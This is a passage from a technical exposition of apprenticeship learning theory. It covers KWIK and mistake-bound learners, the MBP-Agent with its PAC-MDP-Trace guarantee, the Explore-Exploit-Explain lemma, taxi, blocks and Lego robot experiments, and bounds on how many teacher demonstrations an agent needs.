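The last column of the table shows why the problem is harder for a KWIK learner. After both successes, four rules still fit: the lock needs both switches, only switch 1, only switch 3, or neither. These rules give different predictions for the setting 10000, so a KWIK learner has to answer "I don't know". The MB learner predicts, without proof, that the lock stays shut, because it is allowed to assume the strictest rule until a success contradicts it.

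An adversary can force the KWIK learner to say "I don't know" exponentially many times. Suppose the true rule requires all n switches to be on. The adversary first shows the setting with every switch off, then all those with one switch on, then all those with two, and so on. Each failure rules out only the rule that requires exactly the switches that are on, because earlier failures have already ruled out every rule that requires fewer of them. The learner therefore says "I don't know" 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is 31 times for five switches and 1,048,575 times for 20. If the designer knows in advance that the rule requires exactly two of the 20 switches, only 190 rules are possible, and 189 "I don't know" answers are enough.

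This count assumes that somebody else chooses the settings. An agent that can set the switches itself can do much better with this kind of rule. It turns everything on, sees the lock open, and then turns off one switch at a time to find out which ones matter. For five switches, this takes six tries. This doesn't work on an ordinary combination lock, where each switch has one correct position, on or off, and the agent doesn't know any setting that works. Each failed try then eliminates only one of the 2ⁿ combinations. With 20 switches, an agent that never repeats a combination needs about half a million tries on average.

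For this lock, a learner that predicts "stays shut" for every setting until it sees the lock open makes only one mistake. Littlestone uses the same class, functions that are true for a single input, to show that the optimal mistake bound can be much smaller than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. But the bound doesn't help an agent that learns alone. Its model predicts that every setting will fail, so a planner using the model has no reason to try the lock. In a 2011 follow-up paper, Walsh and colleagues call these defaults catastrophic for a lone agent. They are acceptable for an apprentice, because the teacher can open the lock.

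Littlestone had already connected mistake bounds with a form of teaching. In an equivalence query, the learner submits its whole rule, and the teacher either confirms it or returns an input on which the rule is wrong. Any learner with a mistake bound of M can find the true rule with at most M + 1 queries. If the learner submits "the lock never opens", the teacher must return the combination, because it is the only counterexample. A lone agent would take a long time to find it.

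In practice, rules often depend on only a few of many features, and striking out the others one at a time can be slow. If two features out of 1,000 matter, the conjunction learner may make 998 mistakes. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm gives each feature a weight, which it doubles or sets to zero after a mistake. For a rule that depends on k features, it makes at most 2k log₂n + 2 mistakes, or 41 in this example. Littlestone states the bound for rules that need at least one of the k features to be on, and swapping on with off and success with failure extends it to conjunctions. Unlike the conjunction learner, however, Winnow may predict success for an action that then fails, so the conjunction learner may be better where failed actions have serious consequences.

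### Combining learners

The theory covers environments larger than one lock or one jamming door by building their models from small learners and adding up the learners' error bounds.

The simplest construction gives each part of the input space its own learner. For example, a table of transition probabilities has a separate estimate for every state and action. Another construction splits the output, so that one learner predicts a robot's position and another its battery level. If the designer doesn't know which of several classes to use, a third construction runs a learner for each and uses the prediction of whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far. Without noise, the number of mistakes is at most about the number of learners times the best learner's mistake bound.

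Walsh and colleagues add a construction for cases in which a hidden condition determines which kind of outcome follows. Suppose the combination lock secures a chest. A wrong setting gives a reward of −1, and a right one gives a random reward between 0 and 10. KWIK learners can't handle the lock and MB learners can't handle the random reward, so neither type is enough alone. The construction, called an MB-partition, uses an MB learner at the top to predict whether the lock opens. Below it, one learner predicts the reward after a failure and another predicts the average reward after a success.

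The top learner chooses one of the two lower learners, and the agent uses that learner's prediction. The reward then shows which lower learner was the right choice, because a reward of −1 means the lock stayed shut and a reward of 0 or more means it opened. The top learner therefore always receives a correct label, and each observation goes to the right lower learner. The combined prediction can be wrong only if the top learner or the lower learner it chose is wrong, so the total number of mistakes is at most the sum of the three learners' bounds.

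The proof fails if the two sets of outputs overlap. Suppose opening the chest can also give a reward of −1, the same as a closed lock. The agent then can't determine from that reward which label to give the top learner. If it wrongly records a closed lock as open, the conjunction learner permanently removes switches that matter. Walsh and colleagues don't cover this case.

### Tables, formulas and separate features

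Finite environments need the least advance knowledge. The designer supplies the list of states and actions, and the learner treats the probability of each next state as a separate biased coin. With S states and A actions, the KWIK bound is roughly S²A/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The corridor of ten rooms has 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 such coins. Estimating each to within 0.05, with a 95% chance that all are right, takes about 1,800 tries per coin by the formula for jamming doors, or about 360,000 in total. (The real cost is lower, since one step through a door provides data on ten coins at once.)

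For linear models, the designer must supply the right features, and the agent learns their weights. Li and colleagues illustrate this with three routes through a network. Each stretch of road has three known features, and its cost is the sum of those features multiplied by unknown weights. The routes share their first four stretches, each with features [1, 1, 1], and then divide. On its first trip, the agent takes the middle route and finds that the shared stretches cost 3 each and the last stretch, with features [1, 0, 0], costs 1, for a total of 13.

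An agent that fits plausible weights to this data may choose 1, 1 and 1. It then estimates a cost of 14 for each of the other routes and takes the middle one forever. A KWIK learner determines which costs follow from the data. The bottom route ends with the stretches [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0]. The first must cost 2, because it equals [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], and the second is free, so the route costs 14. The top route includes stretches [0, 0, 1], which no combination of the earlier data can produce. The learner therefore outputs "I don't know", and the agent tries the route and finds that it costs only 12.

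A learner with n features needs at most n such answers when there is no noise, because each one adds an independent direction to its data. For noisy data, Walsh and colleagues cite a larger bound of roughly n³/ε⁴, and the learner predicts only for inputs that resemble enough of its earlier data.

Separate features also help when a full table would be too large. A panel of 20 switches has more than a million states. But if each switch's next position depends only on the action and the current positions of three switches, and the designer knows which three, a model with two actions has only 20 × 2 × 8 = 320 probabilities to learn. If the designer knows only that three switches matter, the learner can treat each possible choice of three as a hypothesis and compare the hypotheses' total squared errors. Li and colleagues prove a bound for this comparison that grows only slightly faster than the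 number of hypotheses.

### Rules with alternatives

Some actions work under more than one set of conditions. Suppose a lock opens if switches 1 and 3 are on or if switches 2 and 5 are on. A rule like this, with k alternatives, each a conjunction, is called a k-term-DNF (disjunctive normal form).

The conjunction learner can handle such rules if it gets new features. For k = 2, each new feature stands for a pair of switches and is on when at least one of the two is on. The rule then becomes a conjunction, because the lock opens when the pairs (1, 2), (1, 5), (2, 3) and (3, 5) are all on. Five switches give 15 pairs, counting each switch paired with itself, and the learner starts by requiring all 15 to be on.

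If the lock opens at 10100, the learner strikes out the six pairs made up only of switches 2, 4 and 5. If it opens at 01001, the learner strikes out five more, made up only of switches 1, 3 and 4. The four pairs in the true rule remain. The learner now correctly predicts that 10001 will fail, although switches 1 and 5 each appear in one of the alternatives.

The mistake bound is the number of new features, which grows quickly with the number of alternatives, k. With 20 switches, there are 1,540 new features for three alternatives and about 20 million for ten, so the designer has to know that k is small.

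### Actions with unknown preconditions

STRIPS is a notation from automated planning that describes a state as a list of facts about objects, such as that block b is on block c. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold for it to work, and effects, which add facts to the list and delete others. In the stochastic version, an action has several possible effects, one of which occurs at random.

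Walsh and colleagues give the example of a robot hand putting one block down on another. The hand must be holding the first block, and the second must be a block with nothing on top. If these preconditions hold, the first block ends up on the second with probability 0.8, and nothing happens with probability 0.2. If they don't, the environment returns a special failure signal.

This is another case for an MB-partition. A conjunction learner on top predicts whether the preconditions hold, and a KWIK learner below it estimates the probabilities of the effects. The failure signal keeps the two sets of outputs distinct. Without it, the agent could not tell an unmet precondition from the 20% of attempts in which nothing happens, so the top learner would no longer get reliable labels.

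Walsh and colleagues use linear regression to learn the probabilities of an action's effects, because counting is not enough when one observed change can fit several effects. For example, if an action paints a block red with some probability and otherwise does nothing, the two effects look the same when the block is already red. Regression separates the probabilities by combining observations from different states. Its KWIK bound is roughly |A||Ω|³/ε⁴, where |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| is the number of possible effects.

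The designer must list the possible effects of each action in advance, and the agent learns the action's preconditions and the probability of each effect. One rule covers every pair of blocks, so the mistake bound for the preconditions depends on the number of facts that could appear in the rule, not on the number of blocks. The agent doesn't always find the true preconditions. If the hand only ever holds blocks, the agent may keep the unnecessary condition that the object in the hand is a block, but this will never cause a wrong prediction.

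### Learning when an effect does not occur

In an object-oriented MDP, objects have attributes such as a position, and each action has several possible effects, each with its own condition. Walsh and colleagues give the example of a walker on a line that ends at position 5. A move to the right takes the walker two places on good footing, one place on a frozen wet floor, and none against a wall. Exactly one condition holds at any time, and it determines the effect with certainty.

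There is no failure signal here, and the result doesn't always show which effect occurred. A walker who goes from position 4 to position 5 may have had good footing and been stopped by the end of the line, or may have been on ice. If the agent guessed between these, it might train the wrong condition, but it can rule out the third effect, staying put.

The solution is to learn, for each effect, the conditions under which it does not occur. These are the conditions of all the other effects joined by "or", which makes them a k-term-DNF. Each effect has its own learner, which starts with the strictest rule and so almost never predicts that the effect is absent. The agent predicts the result of any effect that no learner has excluded. The true effect is never excluded, because a strict learner never wrongly predicts that its effect is absent.

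If the prediction is wrong, the effect behind it certainly did not occur, so that effect's learner has made the kind of mistake that lets it strike out features. If several effects would give the same result, as at position 5, the agent can't tell them apart, but it can't make a wrong prediction either. With three effects and five basic facts, such as whether the floor is wet, each learner has 15 pairs to strike out, so the agent can make at most 45 mistakes.

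The designer must supply a small set of possible effects for each action, but each condition may involve any number of facts. Earlier KWIK results for agents without a teacher allowed only short conditions. The argument also holds only if effects follow with certainty. Walsh and colleagues left the case of random effects as an open problem. For a real Lego robot, whose movements are noisy, they supplied the conditions and let the robot learn the effects and their probabilities.

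### Environments without a bound

Some simple rules have no mistake bound. Suppose a robot arm can lift any box up to an unknown weight limit. If the limit is one of 1,024 whole-gram values, the halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes. If the limit can be any real number, an adversary can forever choose boxes that weigh more than the heaviest one the arm has lifted and less than the lightest one it has dropped, and declare each prediction wrong. Kanade notes that this problem affects linear threshold rules in general, although learners handle them well when all inputs come from one fixed distribution.

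The number of mistakes is bounded again if there is a gap around the limit. If every input is at least γ away from the boundary and no input is longer than D, the perceptron, an early learning algorithm, makes at most (D/γ)² mistakes. Boxes in a warehouse may well leave such a gap. But a planner that tries to save trips will load the arm with as much as the model permits, which produces inputs close to the boundary.

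The bounds also assume that the true rule is in the designer's class. Li and colleagues require a KWIK learner to stay within its limit on "I don't know" answers even when this assumption is false, but its predictions may then be wrong. They listed adapting the framework to this case as an open problem. The conjunction learner's predictions can also be wrong when the assumption is false. Suppose a lock opens whenever an odd number of its five switches are on. The lock opens at 10000, and the learner strikes out switches 2 to 5. It opens at 01000, and the learner strikes out switch 1. No conditions remain, so the learner predicts from then on that every setting will open the lock. This is wrong for half of the settings, and the learner cannot restore a condition it has struck out.

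## How does a bound on prediction errors become a bound on demonstrations?

The learners described above make only a limited number of wrong predictions, but a teacher reacts to poor performance. An agent may mispredict what is behind a door that it never needs to open. It may also perform poorly without making a wrong prediction. If its model contains no way of opening a lock, and it then fails to open the lock, the model predicted that failure correctly. Walsh and colleagues proved in 2010 that whenever the agent falls short of its teacher by more than the margin, there is a fair chance that either the agent's own run or the teacher's trace contains something the model predicts wrongly. Because the number of wrong predictions is limited, the number of episodes that call for a demonstration is limited too.

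### The protocol

Each episode begins in a start state, s₀, which may vary between episodes. The agent acts until the episode ends or it has taken H steps. If the teacher believes they have a better policy, they then give a trace from the same s₀. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's teacher, this one can watch the agent fail before deciding what to demonstrate.

Walsh and colleagues leave open how the teacher decides whether to give a trace, but their experiments use the following test. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the teacher's policy. The teacher gives a trace if, at any step, the agent chose an action whose Q is more than ε below that of the teacher's choice. In the corridor without jams, choosing any wrong door leads the teacher to give a trace.

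So may some good actions. Suppose the agent has found a shortcut that the teacher doesn't know how to finish. Q assumes that the teacher takes over after the first step, so it gives the shortcut a low value, and the teacher demonstrates the old, slower route. It would be odd to count this demonstration against the agent. Walsh and colleagues therefore count only valid traces, those the teacher gives when

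V_T(s₀) − ε > V_A(s₀),

where V_T and V_A are the values of the teacher's policy and the agent's policy in the real environment. The agent can outperform its teacher and receive any number of superfluous demonstrations without affecting its score. They don't mislead it either, because it uses a trace as data about the environment and is free to ignore the route.

Walsh and colleagues note that an optimal teacher gives only valid traces. This holds for a teacher who compares the two values from the start state, but not always for one who tests single actions. Suppose the agent chooses badly only in a room it reaches once in 100 episodes, and the bad choice lowers its return by 1. Its average loss is then 0.01 per episode. With ε = 0.1, a teacher who tests single actions would object to the choice, but the trace would not be valid because the average loss is smaller than ε.

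An agent is PAC-MDP-Trace if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of valid traces it receives over its lifetime is at most polynomial in the number of actions, the largest reward, 1/(1 − γ) and the complexity of the environment's description. The discount factor γ takes the place of the horizon here, and the bounds also grow as ε and δ shrink. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", with δ for "probably" and ε for "approximately". The definition adapts PAC-MDP, the standard that Strehl and colleagues apply to agents that learn alone, which counts the steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best possible one. PAC-MDP-Trace replaces the best policy with the teacher's and counts traces instead of steps.

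Taken literally, the definition lets even a very poor agent qualify if the teacher never demonstrates anything, because there are then no valid traces. Walsh and colleagues (2011) describe the same property as a bound on the number of episodes in which V_A is below V_T − ε. The two versions agree as long as the teacher gives a trace after every such episode.

### An agent that trusts its model

The algorithm, MBP-Agent, has two mistake-bounded predictors, one for the next state and one for the reward. At every step, a planner computes the best policy for the current predictions, the agent takes that policy's action, and both predictors receive the result. When the teacher gives a trace, the predictors also receive its transitions and rewards.

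Like the 2005 agent, this one is greedy. Its predictions come with no measure of uncertainty, so the planner treats a guess about an untried door the same as a prediction based on a thousand tries.

### Why every shortfall exposes an error

The proof uses four values, all for the same start state. V_A and V_T are the true values of the agent's and the teacher's policies, and U_A and U_T are their values under the agent's model. Call a state-action pair known if the model currently predicts its outcome accurately enough. By the Simulation Lemma, if a policy almost always stays among known pairs, its U and V differ by at most ε/2. So if U and V differ by more than ε/2, a run of the policy has a non-negligible chance of reaching an unknown pair.

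Walsh and colleagues use this to sort all episodes into three kinds, which give their result its name, the Explore-Exploit-Explain lemma.

In an explore episode, |U_A − V_A| > ε/2, so the model misestimates the value of the agent's own policy. The agent's run is therefore likely to reach an unknown pair and supply data on it, even though the agent does not deliberately explore.

In an exploit episode, |U_A − V_A| ≤ ε/2 and V_A ≥ V_T − ε. The agent is at most ε worse than the teacher, so no valid trace is possible.

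In an explain episode, |U_A − V_A| ≤ ε/2 but V_A < V_T − ε. The agent does badly, and its model is right about how badly, so its own run may contain nothing new. But the planner chose the agent's policy as the best one in the model, which means that U_T ≤ U_A. Putting the inequalities together gives

U_T ≤ U_A ≤ V_A + ε/2 < V_T − ε/2.

The model therefore undervalues the teacher's policy by more than ε/2. By the Simulation Lemma, the teacher's trace is then likely to pass through an unknown pair.

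The corridor without jams shows all three. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the teacher always picks the correct door.

| The agent's model | U_A | V_A | U_T | V_T | Kind of episode | Where the missing data comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any untried door leads to the prize, and the agent opens a wrong one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | explore | the agent's run |
| Any untried door leads nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | explain | the teacher's trace |
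| The ten correct doors are known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | exploit | none needed |

A valid trace can occur only in an explore or explain episode, and both kinds of episode tend to use up some of the limited number of mistakes the predictors can make. This proves the theorem that MBP-Agent is PAC-MDP-Trace in any environment whose transitions and rewards can be learned efficiently by mistake-bounded predictors.

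This argument is simpler than Abbeel and Ng's from 2005. They had to show that the first batch of traces made the model accurate for the teacher's policy and that later data wouldn't make it inaccurate. Here the model may be inaccurate for that policy at first, and may become so again later, because the bound on mistakes holds for any sequence of inputs. The published proof is only a sketch, and it treats the agent's policy as fixed for the whole episode, although the algorithm updates the model, and so possibly the policy, after every step.

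### How likely is "likely"?

The lemma's phrase "with high probability" overstates the chance of reaching an unknown pair. With ten steps, known rewards of up to 1 per step, and ε = 1, suppose a pair counts as known when its modelled probabilities are within 1/400 of the truth. Small errors on known pairs can then contribute at most 1/4 to the gap between U and V. If the gap exceeds 1/2, runs that reach an unknown pair must contribute more than 1/4. Each such run can change the total by at most 10, so these runs must have a probability above 1/40. An explain episode may therefore need many repetitions before a trace gives the agent new information. If the predictors can make at most M mistakes, the expected number of explore and explain episodes is at most about 40 × M.

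M can be enormous. For discounted rewards, Walsh and colleagues make the model's values accurate to ε/2 by requiring an accuracy of ε(1 − γ)/32 from the reward predictor and ε(1 − γ)²/(32γVmax) from the transition predictor, where Vmax is the largest possible value. With γ = 0.9, Vmax = 10 and ε = 1, these come to about 0.003 and 0.000035. For a finite environment with ten states and two actions, substituting the smaller figure for ε in the S²A/ε² bound gives about 170 billion mistakes before logarithmic factors, which, like the bound in the 2005 theorem, is too large to use for planning a training session.

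The theorem gives its most useful counts when neither the environment nor the policies involve chance. A run from a given start is then the same every time, so it either reaches an unknown pair or doesn't, and the factor of 40 disappears.

### Pessimism with and without a teacher

An agent that learns alone can also have explore and exploit episodes, if its policy is compared with the best possible policy instead of the teacher's. But it has no teacher to supply the missing data in an explain episode, so it has to prevent such episodes. KWIK-based agents do this by assuming maximum reward wherever the prediction is "I don't know". The model then never underestimates the best policy's value, V*, by much, so the agent's estimate of its own policy's value, U_A, is at least about V*. If the true value V_A is below V* − ε, the agent must be overestimating its policy by about ε or more, so every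 failure is an explore episode.

This reasoning doesn't hold when the model is pessimistic. An agent that learns alone and sees no reason to try the lock has U_A = V_A = 0, so it correctly predicts that it will fail. Each of its episodes is an explain episode, but it has no teacher to provide the trace.

Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern, in *Efficient Learning of Action Models for Planning*, studied the corresponding problem without a teacher. Their agent plans optimistically, using a model that includes every outcome its experience has not yet ruled out. This model always allows the correct plan, along with many wrong ones, and each wrong plan the agent tries eliminates at least one possibility. The approach requires a deterministic world, because a single observation then rules out all other outcomes of that action in that state.

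A pessimistic agent's model may contain no plan. For environments with STRIPS rules, Walsh and colleagues have the agent act at random for H steps, or end the episode if it can, which leads the teacher to provide a trace. This way of asking for help is acceptable in a simulated blocks world but would be a poor choice in a chemical plant.

### At most n traces for a lock

The earlier lock has five switches, of which only 1 and 3 matter. In this example, the agent must also pull a handle to open it, flipping a switch gives a reward of −1, and ε is 0.5. The agent uses the conjunction learner, which at first assumes that all five switches must be on.

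The agent can open this lock from the start, but it flips more switches than it needs to, so the teacher does better.

| Start | Switches the agent turns on | Switches the teacher turns on | Setting that opens the lock in the trace | Condition struck out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01001 | 1, 3 and 4 | 1 and 3 | 11101 | 4 |
| 01000 | 1, 3 and 5 | 1 and 3 | 11100 | 5 |
| 00000 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 10100 | 2 |

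After three traces the agent flips only the switches that matter. All three episodes are explain episodes, because the agent correctly predicts what its own plan will achieve. Every valid trace contains a success that the agent's rule excluded, so it removes at least one irrelevant switch from that rule. A lock with n switches therefore needs at most n valid traces. The start states in the table were chosen to spread the learning over several episodes. If the first episode had started from 00000, one trace would have been enough.

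On an ordinary combination lock, a single trace gives the whole combination.

For STRIPS rules, the agent needs at most |A| × n valid traces to learn the preconditions, where |A| is the number of actions and n is the number of facts that could appear in one action's precondition. With four actions and ten such facts each, the maximum is 40 traces. *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions* (Walsh and Littman, 2008) had already shown that an agent can't learn general STRIPS rules efficiently from raw experience, but can if a teacher provides solutions on demand. The 2010 paper extended this to actions with random effects. The |A| × n bound doesn't cover the probabilities of those effects, which the agent learns from both its own runs and the traces. A trace that the teacher gives because the agent has a probability wrong may not remove any condition.

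### Taxis and blocks

Walsh and colleagues tested the agent in two simulated environments and on a real robot. The first simulation was the taxi problem, in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid with walls must pick up a passenger and drop them off at one of four places. The agent has to learn how driving works and when it can pick up or drop off a passenger.

Its competitor was DOORMAX, an algorithm that learns without a teacher. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) introduced it. DOORMAX describes each situation by seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is a wall to the west, and compares situations where an action had the same effect. If driving east moves the taxi one cell both with and without a wall to the west, that wall is irrelevant to the move. DOORMAX explores optimistically, as R-max does.

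MBP-Agent reached optimal behaviour in fewer episodes, with four to seven traces per trial. This is expected, because each trace is an extra run by an expert that the episode count leaves out. The taxi problem is also easy enough for DOORMAX to solve alone, so the experiment shows that a teacher saves time on a tractable problem but doesn't test the exponential gap. Diuk and colleagues explain where such a gap would come from. Their algorithm does worst when it sees an exponential number of failures before it first observes the effects it has to learn, and their polynomial bound leaves out the attempts in which nothing happened. A teacher's trace shows the agent those effects directly.

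The second simulation comes closer to the theory's strong claim. The agent had to stack three blocks, with a penalty of 1 per step. Its pick-up and put-down actions worked 80% of the time when their preconditions held, and it also had an unreliable version of each that did nothing 80% of the time. Walsh and colleagues compared four agents and averaged the results over 30 trials.

- An apprentice with an optimal teacher learned the preconditions from a single trace, and avoided the unreliable actions.
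- An apprentice whose teacher used the unreliable actions half the time took longer but ended up performing optimally.
- A KWIK agent that already had the preconditions, and only needed to learn the probabilities, did about as well as the apprentice with the poorer teacher.
- A KWIK agent that had to learn both spent an inordinate number of steps exploring.

The second apprentice outperformed its teacher. Moving a block takes an average of 1.25 attempts with the reliable action, but two for a teacher who picks between the two versions at random. The apprentice learned from the traces how often each version worked, and its planner chose the better one. The first apprentice seems to have avoided the unreliable actions because its teacher never used them. A conjunction learner that has never seen an action succeed assumes that practically everything must be true before the action will work.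 This assumption would also have kept the apprentice from using a better action that its teacher never used. An agent of this kind can improve on its teacher by making better use of the traces, but it is unlikely to discover anything outside them.

With four blocks, an apprentice needed two optimal traces. This is far fewer than the theorem allows, partly because a single trace contains several moves in different situations, and each move can remove many conditions at once. But in the three-block experiment the teacher gave a trace after every episode, so the experiment measures how soon the agent had enough demonstrations, not how many a teacher would have given by judging when the agent needed one.

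### A taxi made of Lego

The robot experiment was a physical version of the taxi problem. *Efficient Apprenticeship Learning with Smart Humans* (Subramanian and Littman, 2010) describes a Lego Mindstorms robot with a gripper, a Rubik's cube as the passenger, and a platform 40 inches square under an overhead camera. A person demonstrated the task by steering the robot from a laptop. The robot received a reward of −1 for every step and 0 for a correct drop-off. In conditions it had not yet seen, its model predicted that an action would change nothing.

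Walsh and colleagues gave the robot a trace after each episode until it had completed the task twice on its own from random starts. When they told it how movement works near the platform's walls, it had six combinations of conditions to learn about and needed five traces and 159 steps of learning. When it also had to learn about walls, there were 60 combinations, and it needed ten traces and 516 steps. Ten times as many combinations took only twice as many traces and a little over three times as many steps. This is encouraging, but they report only one result for each setting and don't say how much it might vary between attempts. Subramanian and Littman, describing what appears to be the same system, report that the robot learned the task from a single demonstration, and don't explain the difference.

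The experiment shows that the protocol can work with imprecise sensors and motors. It provides little evidence about learning preconditions, since the robot had the list of conditions in advance. In theory, an agent without a teacher could also have learned the rest efficiently.

### What the theorem assumes

The teacher has to start from the same state as the agent, s₀. In a laboratory, somebody can put the cube and the robot back where they were. The proof depends on this because it shows that the model undervalues the teacher's policy from s₀, and a trace that starts elsewhere may avoid the parts of the environment that the model predicts incorrectly. The agent must also see its own rewards and the teacher's, or it can't learn to predict them.

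The designer's hypothesis class has to contain the true rule. The Explore-Exploit-Explain lemma doesn't need this assumption. It holds for any model, however wrong, because it only establishes that each shortfall is likely to expose an error. The proof uses the assumption in the next step, which limits how many errors the learner can make. For example, the lock described earlier opens when an odd number of switches are on, and the conjunction learner had struck out every condition. From a start with no switches on, the agent pulls the handle at once and fails. The teacher turns on one switch and succeeds. The learner has nothing left to strike out, so the same thing happens every day after that, even though every trace is valid. Similarly, in the bound that Ross and Bagnell prove for a fixed set of data, more data does not reduce the error of the best model in the class.

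The planner must be good because the explain case depends on U_T ≤ U_A. If the planner missed a policy that was better in the model, the agent could do worse than its teacher even with a perfect model, and no trace would help. The proof still holds with a small planning error. If the planner gets within ε/8 of the best policy in the model, the model's value for the teacher's policy is still too low by more than 3ε/8. Even this may be too hard in large problems. Mehta and colleagues note that optimal planning is hard in most domains, and require only that their planner find a correct plan, however long. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) weakens the requirement by splitting the gap between learner and expert differently. The learner's policy then needs to be nearly as good as the best one in the model only at the states the expert visits.

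The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the teacher can tell when the agent's policy is worse than the teacher's own. In the corridor with jamming doors, even the best policy fails about two times in three. A teacher who judges by results would give a demonstration after each of these failures, and could continue indefinitely. The theorem would still hold because none of these traces would be valid, but it would not limit how many demonstrations the teacher gives.

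The teacher can also make the opposite mistake and overlook episodes in which the agent does worse than the teacher, which leads to more failures. If the teacher notices only half of these episodes, an agent that depends on traces may need about twice as many of them to receive the same demonstrations. Subramanian and Littman include the assumption in their title, where a "smart" human is one who provides valid traces.

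### The price of a failure

Like the 2005 theorem, this one limits how often the agent fails but not how bad each failure can be. Mehta and colleagues' guarantee also limits only the number of mistakes. They concede that even a polynomial number is not always reasonable, for example when learning to fly a real helicopter.

Pessimistic rules offer some protection. As long as its hypothesis class is right, the conjunction learner never wrongly predicts success, so the agent never plans an action whose preconditions don't hold. It fails only by taking a roundabout route or finding no plan. The danger returns if an agent without a plan acts at random to get the teacher's attention.

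*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) uses this property to give a guarantee for cases where no execution may fail. Its agent learns only from recorded successes and assumes the strictest preconditions that fit them. Suppose that in the only recording, a truck drives from A to B while a package is waiting at B. The agent assumes that the truck can make this trip only when the package is at B. It drops this condition after a second recording of the trip with the package elsewhere. The agent does nothing unless it finds a plan, and any plan it finds is certain to work, provided that actions have no random effects and the recordings show the full state.

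The price is that it sometimes gives up on a task it could have done. Stern and Juba prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this happens for at most a fraction ε of new tasks if the number of recordings is at least

(2 ln d × |A|/ε) × (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)),

where |X| is the number of variables that describe a state and d is the largest number of values a variable can take. For ten actions, 20 yes-or-no variables, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 4,000 recordings. The |A| × n count for the same problem would be around 200 valid traces. Much of the difference comes from timing. Stern and Juba's recordings are a random sample from before the agent acts, and many of them repeat what it already has, while a valid trace arrives when the agent has just fallen short. The guarantee also covers only tasks from the same source as the recordings, whereas the mistake bound holds for any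 sequence of start states. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) extends the safe approach to rules with parameters, so that what the agent learns from moving one package applies to all packages.

### No sign that learning is over

Abbeel and Ng's loop ends when the agent passes a test, but MBP-Agent has no such test, and Walsh and colleagues describe their learners as "oblivious" to having matched or exceeded the teacher. Valid traces, like wrong predictions, can still occur after a long run of successes, so the teacher has to keep watching even if the agent has nothing left to learn.

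In practice, someone has to choose a stopping rule. The rule for the Lego robot was two unaided successes, which is weak evidence because a robot that succeeds half the time will pass any given pair of trials with probability 1/4.

Mehta and colleagues have the same problem with their mistake-bounded planner, and say they can't bound the time it takes to converge. They offer a second scheme for cases where the agent must make no mistakes after an initial training period. The agent sets its own practice problems, choosing ones that lead to states where its model still allows more than one outcome for the same action. It stops when it can no longer reach any such state, and its model is then good enough for every goal it can reach in that part of the environment. The scheme requires a deterministic environment, and a simulator or some other place where failed practice does no damage.

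## When should the teacher step in, and when should the agent explore alone?

MBP-Agent never explores on purpose, so its teacher has to demonstrate whatever it doesn't come across by accident. This is reasonable for a combination lock, which the agent could hardly open alone, but wasteful in simpler environments. In a warehouse with 100 squares, for example, the agent might be able to move in four directions, and each episode may start on a different square. If its model assumes that an untried move leads nowhere, the agent stays in the parts it has already seen. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (2011), Walsh and colleagues point out that the number of traces then grows with |S||A|, the number of states times the number of actions, which is 400 here. An agent such as R-max, which treats every untried move as promising, would learn the warehouse by driving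 around it without a teacher.

The goal is for the agent to explore wherever it can do so efficiently, and for the teacher to demonstrate only what the agent can't efficiently learn alone.

### Counting only the demonstrations

The 2010 standard, PAC-MDP-Trace, counts every episode in which the agent falls short of the teacher by more than ε. An exploring agent scores badly because many of its episodes fall short. Walsh and colleagues therefore introduced the teacher interaction (TI) bound. It is the number of traces that guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the agent takes only polynomially many steps with V_A < V_T − ε between consecutive traces or after the last one.

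The warehouse has a TI bound of zero because the agent can learn it alone in polynomial time. A combination lock, which the agent can't open efficiently without help, has a bound of one.

The TI bound is never larger than the PAC-MDP-Trace bound. If an agent gets a trace after each episode in which it falls short, and this happens at most 40 times, then 40 traces are enough to keep the number of poor steps polynomial. A good schedule may need fewer.

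The definition assumes that a teacher's time is far more valuable than an agent's. This is easier to accept for a simulated agent than for a helicopter, because a helicopter's poor steps also cost money, and a polynomial bound can still allow millions of them.

### Learners that may err and may say "I don't know"

To divide the work this way, the agent has to separate what it can explore from what it can't. A KWIK learner answers "I don't know" whenever it has not yet established the output, but for some simple rules it gives that answer exponentially often. A mistake-bound learner can handle those rules, but it never signals what it hasn't established. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum combined the two in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010). Their learner may predict or say "I don't know", and it sees the true output either way. They fix the number of mistakes allowed and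 ask how few "I don't know" answers the learner needs.

Allowing even one mistake can greatly reduce how often the agent must say "I don't know". The bar owner with 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker may have to say it 379 times if no prediction may be wrong. An owner who may be wrong once can count how many of the remaining pairs imply a fight and how many a quiet evening. If the smaller group has at least 20 pairs, the owner says "I don't know", and the evening's outcome eliminates at least 20 pairs. Otherwise the owner predicts what the larger group implies. If that prediction is wrong, at most 19 pairs remain, and the owner needs at most 18 more "I don't know" answers to identify the right one. In total, the owner says "I don't know" fewer than 40 times.

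A learner that may make k mistakes on a class of |H| rules needs at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) "I don't know" answers. Sayedi and colleagues relate this to a puzzle in which someone with two identical eggs must find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake, and a building of 100 floors takes about 14 drops.

This method has to list all the remaining rules, which is impractical for large classes, so there is also a fast algorithm for disjunctions, which are rules that require at least one of certain switches to be on. For example, a lamp with six switches might light when switch 2 or switch 5 is on. The learner sorts the switches into relevant, irrelevant and unresolved, and remembers pairs of unresolved switches of which at least one must be relevant. If the answer follows from what it has established, it gives that answer. Otherwise it predicts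 "lights" when three or more unresolved switches are on, or when two are on and at least one of them belongs to one of these pairs. In all other cases it says "I don't know".

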